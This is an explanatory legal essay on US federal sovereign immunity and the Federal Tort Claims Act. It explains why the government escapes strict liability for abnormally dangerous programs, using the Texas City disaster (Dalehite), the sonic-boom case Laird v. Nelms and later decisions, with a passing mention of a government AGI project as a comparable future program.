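# Government immunity and strict liability for dangerous state programs

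## What protects a government from being sued?

Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. In 1946, the US Congress consented to some suits under tort law, which lets injured people sue for money, but the terms of that consent still protect federal agencies from some claims that private companies face. For example, a company that blasts rock must generally pay for damage to its neighbors, however careful its crew was, but the neighbors have no tort claim against a federal agency that sets off the same charge with the same care.

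Those terms matter most where a state program can injure thousands of people in one accident. Explosives plants and nuclear weapons tests are the historical cases. A government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, would raise the same question.

Most tort cases between private parties depend on negligence, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The victim must prove both that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. If a quarry took every sensible precaution and still cracked a neighbor's foundation, it was not negligent, so under this standard the neighbor bears the loss.

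Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities (older opinions call them "ultrahazardous"), which stay risky even when people do them well. Blasting is the textbook example. A quarry's neighbor must still prove that the blast cracked the foundation, but the quarry's precautions are no defense. The usual justification is that whoever chooses to run such a risk should pay for the harm, rather than bystanders who had no say in it. Carelessness can also be hard to prove, because an explosion tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong and the defendant has most of what survives. A victim who has to prove carelessness may therefore lose even when the defendant was careless.

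### From private bills to the Tort Claims Act

For about a century and a half, people injured by federal employees could not sue the United States. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, explains in its guide *Federal Tort Claims Act* that their only options were to sue the employee, who often had too little money to pay, or to ask Congress for a private bill, a statute that pays a particular claimant.

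Private bills took up a lot of Congress's time. In 1939 and 1940 alone, Congress considered more than 1,700 of them and passed over 300, according to figures cited in the Congressional Research Service overview *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023). Critics also thought the system was unjust because a claimant's chances depended on political favor as much as on the injury.

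Congress debated alternatives to the private bill for nearly thirty years before it passed the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) in 1946, as one title of a larger statute reorganizing Congress. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Texas City disaster case, the U.S. Supreme Court called the private bill "notoriously clumsy." The Court also found that legislators had been thinking mainly of ordinary accidents. Careless driving by federal employees was the recurring example in successive drafts.

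Congress had reasons not to go further. Large judgments cost taxpayers money, and officials who fear lawsuits may put avoiding them ahead of serving the public. But as Contino and Kuersten note, liability also compensates victims and gives the government a reason to supervise its employees. In the 1946 Act, Congress compromised by consenting broadly to suit in one section and listing many exceptions in another.

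### The waiver

A waiver is a statute by which a government consents to be sued, on terms the statute sets. The FTCA's waiver, in section 1346(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, covers only claims against the United States for money for injury to a person or property. The claimant must show that a federal employee, while doing their job, caused the injury through a "negligent or wrongful act or omission," and that local law would make a private person liable for the same conduct. Local law here means the law of the place where the employee acted.

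The requirement that the wrongdoer be an employee excludes many claims. Employees include members of the armed forces and some people who act for an agency without being on its payroll, but not independent contractors. Federal agencies use contractors for much of their most technical work, and a person harmed by a contractor's carelessness has to sue the contractor.

Because of the private-person condition, the Act contains almost no tort law of its own. A federal judge applies the tort law that the state's courts would apply to a private defendant. The same federal mistake can therefore lead to payment in one state and none in another, and a state's cap on damages can also limit what the United States pays. The judge uses the law of the state where the employee acted, which may not be the state where the harm occurred. The condition also excludes claims for violations of the Constitution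 as such, since private people are not liable for those under state tort law.

The Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972) that the phrase "negligent or wrongful" does not cover strict liability for ultrahazardous activity. This keeps a blasting agency from being held strictly liable even in a state that makes quarries pay without fault, where the "private person" condition alone would seem to make the agency pay too.

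### The exceptions

A claimant who satisfies every condition of the waiver can still lose under section 2680, where Congress listed thirteen kinds of claim for which it kept immunity. Some protect a whole activity, such as quarantines or the regulation of the monetary system, and others protect only certain conduct. Four of them bear on dangerous state programs:

- § 2680(a), the discretionary-function exception, keeps immunity for choices that involve policy judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused," in the wording that OpenJurist's *28 USC 2680* reproduces.
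- § 2680(h), the intentional-tort exception, keeps it for assault, battery and similar deliberate wrongs, except some by law enforcement officers.
- § 2680(j), the combatant-activities exception, keeps it for claims arising from military combat "during time of war."
- § 2680(k), the foreign-country exception, keeps it for any claim arising in a foreign country.

The courts have added a bar that is not on the list. Under the Feres doctrine, established in 1950, service members cannot sue the United States for injuries incident to their service.

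If even one exception applies, the court has no jurisdiction, meaning no power to hear the claim, so the case can end before anyone examines whether the employee was careless. In practice, the discretionary-function exception defeats most of the claims that fail this way. Contino and Kuersten report that the government has used it successfully in cases about exposure to radiation, asbestos, Agent Orange and HIV.

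### Bringing a claim

Before suing under the FTCA, a claimant must write to the agency whose employees caused the injury, describe what happened and demand a definite sum. The deadline for this claim is two years, ordinarily counted from the injury. If the claimant could not yet have known of the injury or its cause, the two years start when those facts become known, which is important for diseases that appear decades after an exposure.

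The sum a claimant requests caps any later award unless the claimant shows new facts or evidence that nobody could reasonably have found earlier. After a large disaster, people may file before they know how sick they will become, and the cap could greatly reduce what some of them recover if a court thinks the later illness was foreseeable.

The agency may then settle, refuse or do nothing. If it refuses, the claimant has six months to sue. If it does nothing for six months, the claimant may treat that as a refusal. Most claims never reach a courtroom. The Postal Service received about 15,000 tort claims in the 1998 fiscal year and paid about 11,000 before any lawsuit.

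If the case goes to trial, a federal judge decides it without a jury, because Congress feared that jurors would be generous with the Treasury's money. The judge cannot award interest for the period before judgment or punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the claimant. The claimant usually pays their own lawyer out of whatever they win.

Victims have more difficulty winning a judgment against the United States than collecting the money. Successful claimants are paid from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation at the Treasury, so Congress does not have to vote on each award. Contino and Kuersten put FTCA payments at about $525 million in fiscal year 2022. One appeals court upheld an award of more than $100 million to several men who went to prison after misconduct by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The United States could pay almost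 any judgment, whereas a private firm that caused a catastrophe might go bankrupt long before it had paid its victims.

### Why suing the employee usually fails

Before 1946, victims could sue only the individual employee. In 1988, Congress passed the Westfall Act, which makes federal employees personally immune from tort suits over what they do within the scope of their jobs. Legislators feared that the entire federal workforce would otherwise face the threat of personal lawsuits. As a result, victims usually can't sue the employee instead when the government is immune.

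When someone sues a federal employee, the Attorney General may certify that the employee was doing their job at the time. The United States then replaces the employee as the defendant, and the case continues in federal court under the FTCA, subject to all of its exceptions. If the Attorney General declines to certify this, the employee can ask the judge to do so. The government cannot make the employee reimburse it for what it pays.

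The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Smith* (1991) that a federal employee stays immune even when an exception also protects the government. If a federal scientist carelessly released something harmful from a laboratory abroad, the foreign-country exception would bar a claim against the United States and the Westfall Act would bar one against the scientist, leaving the victim with no tort claim against either.

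Federal employees can still be sued personally in two situations. If they acted outside the scope of their job, they are liable and the United States is not. In one case, a federal agent crashed into a motorcyclist after a quarrel on the road, and the court dismissed the claim against the government because the quarrel was a private matter. The Westfall Act also leaves open suits against individual employees for violating the Constitution, though courts allow these only in limited circumstances. Congress designed the FTCA to make it easier to sue the government for damages, but the legal scholar Steve Vladeck argues in *213. The Federal Tort Claims Act*, an issue of his newsletter on the Supreme Court, that later rulings and amendments like these have made it harder.

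### How the current Court reads the exceptions

The government's protection therefore depends heavily on how broadly judges read the exceptions, and in two recent cases the current justices have kept close to the words of the Act. In 2017 a navigation device led FBI agents to the wrong house near Atlanta, where they broke down a family's door, set off a stun grenade and held people at gunpoint. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) recounts that the justices unanimously let the family's suit continue. They rejected a defense that a lower court had drawn from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, partly because Congress had not included it among the Act's defenses. But they also relied on the text when they refused to let the special provision for law enforcement officers override the discretionary-function exception, although some of the legislative history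 favored the family.

The same approach split the U.S. Supreme Court five to four in *United States Postal Service et al. v. Konan*, decided on February 24, 2026. Lebene Konan rented out rooms in two houses she owned in Euless, Texas. She alleged that postal workers deliberately withheld her mail and her tenants' mail for two years because they disliked that a Black woman owned the houses and leased rooms to white people. Tenants left, and she lost rent. The government disputed her account, but the Court had to take it as true at this stage.

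Section 2680(b) preserves the government's immunity from claims arising from the "loss, miscarriage, or negligent transmission" of mail. The Court had to decide whether mail that a carrier deliberately refuses to deliver has been lost or miscarried. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, relied on what the words ordinarily meant in 1946. Dictionaries of the time defined a miscarriage of mail as its failure to reach its destination, whatever the cause, and a 1911 newspaper had described letters in a stolen pouch as having miscarried. "Loss" meant being deprived of something, and a person can lose property to a thief. Thomas added that the Postal Service delivers over 300 million items a day, so suits over missing mail would burden the courts and the government.

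Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent also began with ordinary speech, noting that people lose their keys by misplacing them, not by giving them to their children. Her better argument is that the third term, "negligent transmission," leaves out deliberate wrongdoing, yet on the majority's reading almost any deliberate wrong done to a letter still falls within the exception as a loss or a miscarriage. Thomas answered that Congress probably used overlapping terms to keep complaints about mail out of court. That is possible, but it means the word "negligent" excludes very little. Sotomayor also relied on earlier decisions requiring judges to apply an exception to what its words and reason cover, "no less and no more," to avoid defeating the purpose of the waiver, a rule Thomas did not address.

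The Trump administration's warning of a flood of lawsuits (AP, 2026) looks weaker than the argument from the text. *Supreme Court Rules for Postal Service in Mail Delivery Dispute* (Fischer, 2026) notes that every other federal appeals court to consider the question had barred such claims, so there was little evidence about whether allowing them would cause a flood. Sotomayor pointed out that a claimant would still have to show that the employee was acting within the job and that no other exception applied.

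Five justices let the postal exception cover deliberate and allegedly malicious conduct because its words were broad enough in 1946. Undelivered mail is very different from an explosion, and the postal exception has its own peculiar wording. But the combatant-activities and foreign-country exceptions are also broadly worded, and neither has a word like "negligent" that a claimant could use to argue for a narrower reading. Vladeck stresses that people can still ask a court to order the Postal Service to stop ongoing misconduct, but such an order does not pay for harm already done. Konan's suit went back to the appeals court because the justices had not decided whether the exception barred all of her claims.

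## Why did the victims of the Texas City explosion lose in court?

Two ships loaded with fertilizer from federal plants exploded at Texas City, Texas, in April 1947, less than nine months after the FTCA became law. A trial judge found that federal officials had been careless at almost every stage of making and shipping the fertilizer. The victims still lost, because the Supreme Court read the discretionary-function exception broadly enough to cover even the specifications for the fertilizer's paper bags.

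### The fertilizer program

After the Second World War, the United States had to feed the people of the countries it occupied, mainly Germany and Japan. There was too little food to send and, as Judge Rives noted in *In Re Texas City Disaster Litigation* (1952), too few ships to carry it. Fertilizer would help these countries grow their own food, but it was scarce too. In May 1946, the Under-Secretary of War suggested making it in ordnance plants, the weapons and ammunition factories that had closed when the war ended. The Cabinet approved, and the Army took charge.

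The plants could make ammonium nitrate, a nitrogen fertilizer that the military also mixed with TNT to fill bombs. The Army hired private companies, including du Pont and Hercules Powder, to run the plants. But an Army office, the Field Director of Ammunition Plants, wrote the specifications, and Army officers at each plant were responsible for applying them.

Ammonium nitrate clumps when wet and becomes hard to spread on a field, so the plants added clay and a water-repellent coating of petrolatum, rosin and paraffin. The coating could burn, and ammonium nitrate helps other materials burn. The plants then packed the grains, at about 200°F, into 100-pound bags made of six layers of paper. Each bag listed the name "Fertilizer (Ammonium Nitrate)," the nitrogen content and the weight, but had no warning about fire or explosion.

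The Army's plants could not meet the early demand for fertilizer, so the Army bought some from private producers, sent it abroad and later let those producers buy replacements from its own output. One of them, the Lion Oil Company, bought the fertilizer that later exploded and resold it to a French government purchasing council. The Army sent it by rail to Texas City, where the council stored it for three weeks and then had stevedores load it onto ships. No federal employee was handling the bags when they caught fire.

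### The explosions

At about 8 a.m. on April 16, stevedores opened a hold of the French steamship *Grandcamp* and smelled smoke. Insurance engineers reconstructed what happened next in *Texas City, Texas, Disaster*, a report that the Fire Prevention and Engineering Bureau of Texas and the National Board of Fire Underwriters completed two weeks later. The stevedores tried containers of water and a fire extinguisher, then called for a hose, but someone ordered them not to use it because water would damage the cargo. The captain had the hatches closed and steam piped into the holds. Crews at sea normally used steam to cut off a fire's air, but heated ammonium nitrate gives off its own oxygen.

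The *Grandcamp* exploded at 9:12 a.m. The blast killed all 26 firefighters on the dock, wrecked the Monsanto chemical plant beside it, raised a wave more than 15 feet high and started fires around the port. The *High Flyer*, carrying about 1,000 tons of the fertilizer and 2,000 tons of sulfur, also caught fire. Tugs could not pull it clear, and it exploded shortly after 1 a.m. the next day, after most people had left the area.

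Nobody knows exactly how many people died. By April 29, the insurance engineers had counted 433 bodies and about 135 missing people. The *Grandcamp* anchor monument records 576 dead, according to the University of Houston Libraries' *Texas City 1947 Disaster Photographs*, while the Bullock Museum's *Shrapnel from Texas City Explosion* estimates 581. The engineers reported over 2,000 injured, but later congressional hearings, cited in HeinOnline's *The Explosion That Destroyed Texas City*, put the number at 3,500. The engineers estimated property damage at $35 million to $40 million, excluding the ships and their cargoes. Vale Fitzpatrick's history for the Portal to Texas History puts the total at about $100 million and adds that the town condemned a third of its houses, leaving about 2,000 people homeless.

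The cause of the first fire is also unknown. The government blamed stevedores for smoking near the cargo, while the victims argued that the fertilizer had heated up until it ignited by itself.

### The trial and the first appeal

About 8,485 people brought 273 lawsuits against the United States, and the total later grew to about 300 claims worth $200 million. The parties agreed to try one case fully and let its result on negligence settle the others. They chose the suit that Elizabeth Dalehite and her son had brought for the death of her husband, Captain Henry Dalehite.

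The Dalehites could not point to a careless act by any one worker, and instead alleged more than 80 kinds of negligence by the government as a whole. In his closing argument, their lawyer blamed "the whole Government," from the President down to the "dishwashers in the cafeteria."

After a trial of about 90 days, the judge ruled for the Dalehites on every allegation and awarded them $75,000. He found that officials had stopped investigating the fertilizer before they knew how dangerous it was. He also found that they then chose a coating that made it more explosive, packed it hot in bags that burned easily, and failed to warn the railroads, the ships or the city. He listed some 160 federal employees who had contributed to the disaster, and he concluded that the government should never have made the fertilizer at all.

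In 1952 all six judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, voted to overturn this judgment, but they disagreed about why. Judge Rives wrote for three of them. He thought the FTCA makes the government liable for wrongs by particular employees, but does not treat it as a single manufacturer that knows whatever any of its employees knows. He also held that the discretionary-function exception protected the main decisions about making and shipping the fertilizer. A court decides whether someone was negligent by asking whether the benefit justified the risk, and Rives thought Congress had left that question to the officials in charge.

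Judge Strum disagreed with this reading of the law. He accepted that the government was free to decide whether to make fertilizer, but wrote that once it started, it owed the same care as a private company. He voted against the victims only because he saw no carelessness. The fertilizer had traveled safely by rail and on many earlier ships, and he believed it exploded because the crews had packed it too tightly between decks.

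Chief Judge Hutcheson, joined by Judge Borah, wanted a new trial. Among other errors, the trial judge had stopped the government from taking depositions because it would not hand over FBI records. But Hutcheson thought the victims could still win if they proved that a careful manufacturer would have given more warning. The six judges were therefore evenly split on whether the exception protects the government when it carries out a policy carelessly.

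### What the Supreme Court decided

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the victims in 1953, with two justices not taking part. Justice Stanley Reed, writing for the majority, assumed that the trial judge's findings of negligence were correct but held that the courts had no power to hear the claims.

Reed interpreted the discretionary-function exception to cover both the decision to start a program and the plans, specifications and schedules for running it. "Where there is room for policy judgment and decision, there is discretion," he wrote. He extended the same protection to employees who follow such a plan, reasoning that a victim could otherwise get around the exception by suing over the subordinate's actions instead of the superior's decision.

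Hardly anyone disputed that the Cabinet's decision to export fertilizer was discretionary. Reed held that the officials running the program also had discretion over how much more testing to do. He then went through the four faults that the trial judge had found in the manufacturing, and held that each of them followed from a written plan of June 1946:

- **Coating:** Without it the fertilizer would have caked, so the choice affected whether the program could work at all.
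- **Temperature:** In January 1947, after a boxcar of the fertilizer caught fire, the railroads' Bureau of Explosives suggested packing it cooler. Plant commanders advised against this because it would raise costs or cut production. Rives reported that output would have fallen to less than half of what the program needed.
- **Bags:** The plan specified the type of bag, including moisture-proof paper.
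- **Labels:** Federal shipping rules classed the material as an oxidizer at most, and did not require even that label on bags under 200 pounds. If the Army could have sought a different classification, its choice not to was discretionary.

The victims also blamed the Coast Guard for failing to supervise how the ships were loaded. Reed held that the exception covered this too, because deciding what safety rules to impose resembles making law. Their complaint about how the Coast Guard fought the fire failed the FTCA's private-person condition instead, because state law had long barred suits against public fire departments for fighting fires badly.

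Finally, the victims argued that the government owed them damages even without proof of fault, because it had made something inherently dangerous. Reed rejected this in two paragraphs. The FTCA requires a "negligent or wrongful act or omission," while strict liability, which he called "absolute liability," applies regardless of how the defendant behaves. The victims had argued that "wrongful" must cover something beyond negligence. Reed agreed, but he concluded from a Senate hearing that legislators had been thinking of trespasses, which a person can commit without being careless. This part of the ruling does not depend on the discretionary-function exception, so it would defeat a strict liability claim even where no official had any discretion. The Court relied on it nineteen years later in *Laird v. Nelms*.

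### The government as a manufacturer

Justice Robert Jackson dissented, joined by Justices Hugo Black and Felix Frankfurter. He agreed that nobody should be able to sue over the decision to send aid. But he thought the exception was meant for powers that only a government has, such as issuing rules that bind the public. When the government makes, stores or ships goods, he argued, it does the same work as a company and should owe the same care. Companies also weigh safety against cost, and they are liable if they do it badly. Jackson did not think officials should be immune every time they weighed "care against cost" or chose to keep silent about a danger.

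Jackson also thought the government had clearly been careless. It had made the fertilizer under an explosives patent, in former ordnance plants, with advice from explosives companies. An earlier federal program had paid for tests of the fire and explosion risks, then stopped them against the laboratory's recommendation. Jackson believed that anyone who sells a product that might explode must find out how dangerous it is and warn the people who handle it. He thought it was no defense that private manufacturers took no more precautions, since accepting this excuse would allow "one free disaster" for each new product.

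The exception's wording favors the majority. It protects discretion even when an official abuses it, and it does not distinguish between regulating and manufacturing. In 1942 a Justice Department official told Congress that the exception would cover "the execution of a Federal project," which sounds a lot like the fertilizer program. The temperature decision also involved policy in a way that a fertilizer company's would not, because halving production would have meant less food in occupied countries.

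The committee reports support the majority less than Reed suggested. They mention flood-control and irrigation projects only when discussing claims in which the victim shows no negligence and argues simply that a private person would be liable for the same conduct. This supports Reed's ruling on strict liability. It has little bearing on a case in which a judge had found negligence at every stage, although the reports also say that the exception covers discretionary acts "even though negligently performed."

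The majority's reasoning is weakest on the manufacturing details. If headquarters carelessly sets a temperature in a plan, the government is immune, but if a plant foreman carelessly chooses the same temperature, the government may be liable. An agency could therefore gain protection by writing more detailed instructions, even if they made nobody safer. Jackson complained that victims could then sue only over the mistakes of "file clerks and truck drivers."

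A letter quoted in one of Reed's footnotes also makes the temperature look less like a policy decision. Captain Hirsch, who commanded one of the plants, asked headquarters to set a maximum loading temperature because the heat was damaging the bags. Headquarters replied that this was "a matter of process control" and did not belong in the specifications. Reed could answer that the plan already told workers to start emptying the kettles at 200°F, so refusing to set a lower limit was also a decision. But the people involved were discussing damaged bags and production costs. Jackson found no sign that anyone had knowingly accepted the risk of an explosion to make more fertilizer.

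Reed's answer on labels is incomplete too. The shipping rules may explain what was printed on the bags, but the trial judge had also faulted the Army for not warning the carriers and the city directly, and Reed did not identify any decision to withhold that warning.

Jackson ended by saying that the majority had only amended the old doctrine that the king can do no wrong, so that it now read, "The King can do only little wrongs." But he did not dispute Reed's ruling on strict liability. He argued only that the government had been careless and should pay for that. Hutcheson, the appeals judge most sympathetic to the victims, had called them "wholly mistaken" to claim damages without fault. None of the thirteen judges who decided the two appeals supported that claim.

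### Was the explosion foreseeable?

Even if Jackson had won a fourth vote, negligence would still have been disputed. The National Board of Fire Underwriters and its Texas colleagues listed several earlier accidents with ammonium nitrate. In 1921 a pile of a related fertilizer exploded at Oppau, Germany, killing 450 people. But blasting charges had apparently set it off, and two other accidents on the list happened at plants handling military explosives. Two railcars of ammonium nitrate had burned in 1925, apparently without exploding. About 75,000 tons of the government's type of fertilizer had passed through Texas City in the six months before the disaster.

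The same question decided a later case against the French government, which owned the *Grandcamp*, and the shipping line that acted as its agent. The trial judge found that the captain had negligently allowed smoking near the cargo and failed to put out the fire early. The Fifth Circuit reversed the decision in *Republic of France & Compagnie Generale Transatlantique v. United States* (Rives, 1961). It held that the captain could have foreseen a fire but not an explosion, so neither the French government nor the shipping line was liable for the damage the explosion caused.

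By then, most of the claims against the French belonged to the United States, which had acquired them when it paid victims under the Texas City Relief Act of 1955. Rives agreed with the French that it would be "ironic" for the United States to win by arguing that a ship's captain should have recognized a danger its own officials had missed. Hutcheson dissented. He argued that a defendant who could foresee some harm from a fire could be liable without having foreseen exactly how it would happen, and that the majority was wrong to rely on *Dalehite*, which was decided under the discretionary-function exception. Hutcheson was right about the basis of *Dalehite*, but Reed had encouraged the confusion. After assuming that the government was negligent, Reed added that past experience had shown the fertilizer "could be handled safely in the manner it was handled here."

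## Why does the United States owe nothing when no one was at fault?

The discretionary-function exception already barred the Texas City victims' claims, so they would have lost even without Reed's two paragraphs on strict liability. At least one federal appeals court therefore treated those paragraphs as a side remark and kept holding the government liable without fault. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage to one house.

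### A sonic boom over North Carolina

Jim Nick Nelms lived with his family near Nashville, North Carolina. On November 14, 1968, an Air Force plane from California passed over on a training flight, at 70,000 feet or more and three times the speed of sound. An aircraft flying that fast creates a pressure wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom, and even a skilled pilot can't prevent it. Nelms claimed that sonic booms had cracked his walls so badly that the house was beyond repair, and he asked for $16,000.

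The Air Force could have paid Nelms under the Military Claims Act without finding fault, but its engineer concluded that a sonic boom could not have caused the cracks. Nelms then sued under the FTCA, but he could not afford a lawyer. George Allen told the U.S. Supreme Court that he was 87 and semi-retired when the chief judge of the appeals court asked him to represent Nelms.

Nelms could not show that anyone had been careless. A general had authorized the training, planners had set the route, speed and altitude, and the pilot had followed their plan. The trial judge ruled for the government under the discretionary-function exception, without holding a trial on what cracked the walls.

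The Fourth Circuit revived the suit in *Nelms v. Laird* (1971). Judge Butzner held that the exception did not apply, because an Air Force regulation directed commanders to plan "maximum protection" for civilians and because the Air Force had deliberately released a force that it knew might do damage. He based liability without negligence on an earlier decision of his own court.

In *United States v. Praylou* (1953), decided a few months after *Dalehite*, the Fourth Circuit held the government liable without proof of negligence. A government plane had crashed and exploded on Sandy Praylou's property in South Carolina, destroying his barn and livestock and seriously injuring three of his children. A state statute made aircraft owners pay for damage on the ground even if they had not been negligent. Judge John Parker reasoned that when a state makes people pay for inflicting an injury, inflicting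 that injury is a "wrongful act" under the FTCA. He thought it absurd for the government to pay when an employee drives a truck into a house but not when an employee crashes an airplane into it.

Parker distinguished *Dalehite* as a case about possessing dangerous property, whereas in *Praylou* federal employees had caused the damage by operating an aircraft. The distinction is weak, because Reed had written about the decision to engage in a dangerous activity, which describes flying at least as well as storing fertilizer. Warren Burger, one of the government's lawyers in *Praylou*, later joined the majority that rejected Parker's reasoning when he was Chief Justice.

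North Carolina had no such statute in force by 1968, but its courts held blasters strictly liable. Butzner asked whether supersonic flight was also ultrahazardous, which usually meant that an activity was not in common use and carried a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not remove. The Air Force had conceded in its own regulation that sonic booms might cause damage despite every precaution, and Butzner did not let the government argue otherwise. He sent the case back for a trial on whether the booms had damaged the house and by how much. Nelms could also add a claim that the government had taken his property.

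### Rehnquist's argument and Stewart's answers

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to two, so the trial never took place on those terms. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, held that the waiver's phrase "negligent or wrongful act or omission" sets a "uniform federal limitation" on the kinds of acts for which the United States can be sued. A claimant must show negligence or some other misconduct before state law matters. North Carolina could make private parties pay for sonic booms, but it could not make a careful flight wrongful under the federal statute.

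Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought the phrase covered everything state law treats as a tort. Congress had listed its exceptions in section 2680, and strict liability was not among them. He had some good evidence from the bill's history. In 1942 the Senate passed a version that covered only "negligence," and a House committee added the word "wrongful" to reach acts that "may be wrongful but not necessarily negligent." The committee reports of 1946 also described a right to sue on "any tort claim" outside the listed exceptions. The law professor Cornelius Peck later argued that the Act's main purpose was to let state law decide what is wrongful, and that the Court had replaced state law with its own. The Eastern District of California quoted his criticism in *In Re Bomb Disaster at Roseville, Cal., on April 28* (1977).

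Rehnquist still has the better reading of the words. The waiver separately requires that a private person be liable under state law, so if "wrongful" meant "tortious under state law," the phrase "negligent or wrongful" would add nothing. Stewart also explained that strict liability applies to activities so valuable that society chooses not to prohibit them, and "wrongful" is an awkward word for such an activity when someone carries it out with care.

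Rehnquist also relied on a memorandum that the House Judiciary Committee used in 1942 to explain an early draft of the discretionary-function exception. The committee wanted to rule out suits over authorized activities, such as flood-control projects, when the claimant showed no wrongful act and argued only that the same conduct by a private individual would be "tortious." Stewart objected that this history concerned the exception, which the majority had expressly declined to rely on.

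He was right about that, but the memorandum still weakens his position. Its drafters assumed that conduct could be tortious without being wrongful, while Stewart and Parker treated the two words as equivalent. If the passage explains only the exception, the exception appears to bar a claim like Nelms's. Stewart concluded that it did not, because a judge applying strict liability decides only whether the activity caused the damage and how much the damage cost, not whether the Air Force was wise to fly there. This is a persuasive account of why courts should leave policy to officials, but it does not fit the flood-control example, in which the committee wanted to bar suits that involved no criticism of anyone's judgment.

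The majority's weakest argument relied on Congress's silence. After *Dalehite*, Congress held hearings and compensated the Texas City victims, and nobody at those hearings tried to change the Court's interpretation of the Act. Rehnquist took this as a reason to keep that interpretation. But Congress was deciding whether to pay the victims of one disaster, and the main legal obstacle to their claims had been the discretionary-function exception. Stewart also pointed out that four dissenting justices in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955) had argued that Congress approved of *Dalehite* by leaving it alone, and the majority had still moved away from another part of *Dalehite*.

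Rehnquist's reliance on precedent is more defensible than his reliance on silence, though the precedent was not strong either. Only three other justices had joined Reed, and in 1957 the Court had cited *Praylou* with approval in a footnote. Stewart claimed that people generally understood Reed's statement to be no longer valid. But Major Fred Morrison, an Army lawyer, wrote in *Absolute Liability Under the Federal Tort Claims Act* that most commentators and the vast majority of courts, with the exception of the Fourth Circuit, had agreed that the Act as written did not allow strict liability.

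The last part of the opinion dealt with trespass. Reed had accepted in *Dalehite* that "wrongful" could include some trespasses, and courts in early blasting cases had treated flying debris and shock waves as trespasses. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument, Stewart noted a North Carolina statute that gave landowners the space above their land, subject to a right of harmless flight. Rehnquist answered that under *United States v. Causby* (1946) a plane at high altitude does not invade the property below. Courts by then openly based blasting liability on the danger of the activity, though someone might still call the pressure wave itself an invasion. Rehnquist refused to let claimants bring strict liability in "at the back door" by calling it trespass.

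Stewart drew the opposite conclusion from the resemblance. He reasoned that if Congress meant to cover trespass, and trespass by shock wave is nearly the same as strict liability, then Congress probably meant to cover both. The majority never fully explained which trespasses count. One justice had asked the government's lawyer, Richard Stone, whether the Air Force came close to an intentional wrong when it flew knowing that damage was likely. Stone replied that a statistical certainty of some damage over many flights is what makes an activity ultrahazardous, and does not make any single flight wrongful. That answer is workable for training flights at 70,000 feet, but it would be harder to accept if officials knew which house they were about to damage.

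Stewart's most appealing argument was that it is unfair to make a private road builder pay for a careful blast but not the government. He quoted the Court's earlier explanation, in *Rayonier, Inc. v. United States* (1957), that a loss that may ruin one victim costs each taxpayer little when all of them share it. Morrison added that the federal government is the largest single participant in abnormally dangerous activities, so an exemption for it covers much of that activity. These are good reasons for Congress to change the Act but weaker evidence of what it did in 1946, particularly since the government had negligence in mind when it promised to spread losses, and *Rayonier* itself concerned a negligently handled forest fire.

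The current justices might put less weight on the memorandum and on Congress's silence than Rehnquist did. In *Martin* they refused to recognize a defense that Congress had not listed, which resembles Stewart's objection, and in *Konan* the majority looked for the ordinary meaning of the Act's words in 1946. Neither case concerned strict liability. Even so, the waiver's own wording includes the fault requirement, so a judge who reads the Act closely could disregard most of the history Rehnquist relied on and still agree with his result.

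### The same blast by a builder and by the Army

Suppose a private builder and an Army crew each blast rock in North Carolina. Both use the right charge, cover the rock with mats and warn the neighbors. Each explosion still cracks the foundation of one house, and each repair costs $50,000.

The builder's neighbor has to prove that the blast cracked the foundation and that the repair costs $50,000. The builder's precautions are no defense, so the neighbor recovers the full amount.

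If the Army refuses to pay its neighbor, the neighbor can sue, but to recover under the FTCA he must show that a federal employee committed a negligent or wrongful act. No employee did, so he recovers nothing under that statute, even though the Army admits causing the damage and North Carolina would make a private blaster pay. If the crew had carelessly used twice the charge its orders allowed, the neighbor could recover the $50,000 as damages for negligence.

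On April 28, 1973, about eighteen boxcars of Navy bombs exploded at a rail yard in Roseville, California. The government had made the bombs in Nevada, loaded them into its own boxcars and hired the Southern Pacific railroad to haul them. The victims sued both the railroad and the United States.

In 1976, Chief Judge MacBride ruled that California law made the railroad subject to strict liability because a carrier can spread the cost of such accidents, as LexPlug's *Chavez v. Southern Pacific Transportation Co* explains. A year later, in an Eastern District of California ruling, he dismissed the ultrahazardous-activity claims against the government in two sentences, citing *Dalehite* and *Laird*. The railroad could therefore owe damages without fault for carrying the bombs, but the government that made, loaded and owned them could not.

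### Attempts to plead around the rule

Claimants have tried to bring strict liability claims under other names. Some of the Roseville victims argued that the government had supplied defective bombs and boxcars, relying on the rule that a seller is liable for injuries from a dangerously defective product even if it took "all possible care." MacBride found this argument harder to decide than the ultrahazardous-activity claims because few judges had considered it. In *Winston Brothers Company v. United States* (1973), a Minnesota court had suggested that such a claim might be possible, but it gave no reasons, and the claim before it was too late. MacBride concluded that the FTCA does not cover any tort claim that can succeed without proof of fault.

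Nuisance, which usually means interfering with someone's use of land, has not worked as a substitute either. In *Mann v. United States* (1968), a driver injured in a federal car argued that its worn tires were a nuisance. The Tennessee court said that his claim could rest only on the negligence of federal employees, and that his own carelessness was a defense to it. *Mann* came before *Laird*, but it shows the difficulty, which is that a nuisance claim is barred unless it depends on carelessness, and then it adds little to a negligence claim. Claimants still plead nuisance and trespass alongside negligence, as a landowner did over Army waste from Fort Detrick in the District of Maryland case *Waverley View Investors, LLC v. United States of America* (2015).

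A trespass claim failed in *Iron Partners, LLC v. Maritime Administration*, a case filed in the Western District of Washington in 2008 over debris and diesel buried at a wartime shipyard. The landowner had already spent more than $130,000 on the contamination and expected to spend about $2.5 million more. The government argued that trespass is a form of strict liability. The judge dismissed the claim mainly because the government had discretion over how closely to supervise Kaiser, the contractor that ran the yard. But he added in a footnote that *Laird* would bar any claim that the government must pay for leaving the debris there, regardless of blame. Under that reasoning, a trespass claimant still has to identify what a federal employee did wrong.

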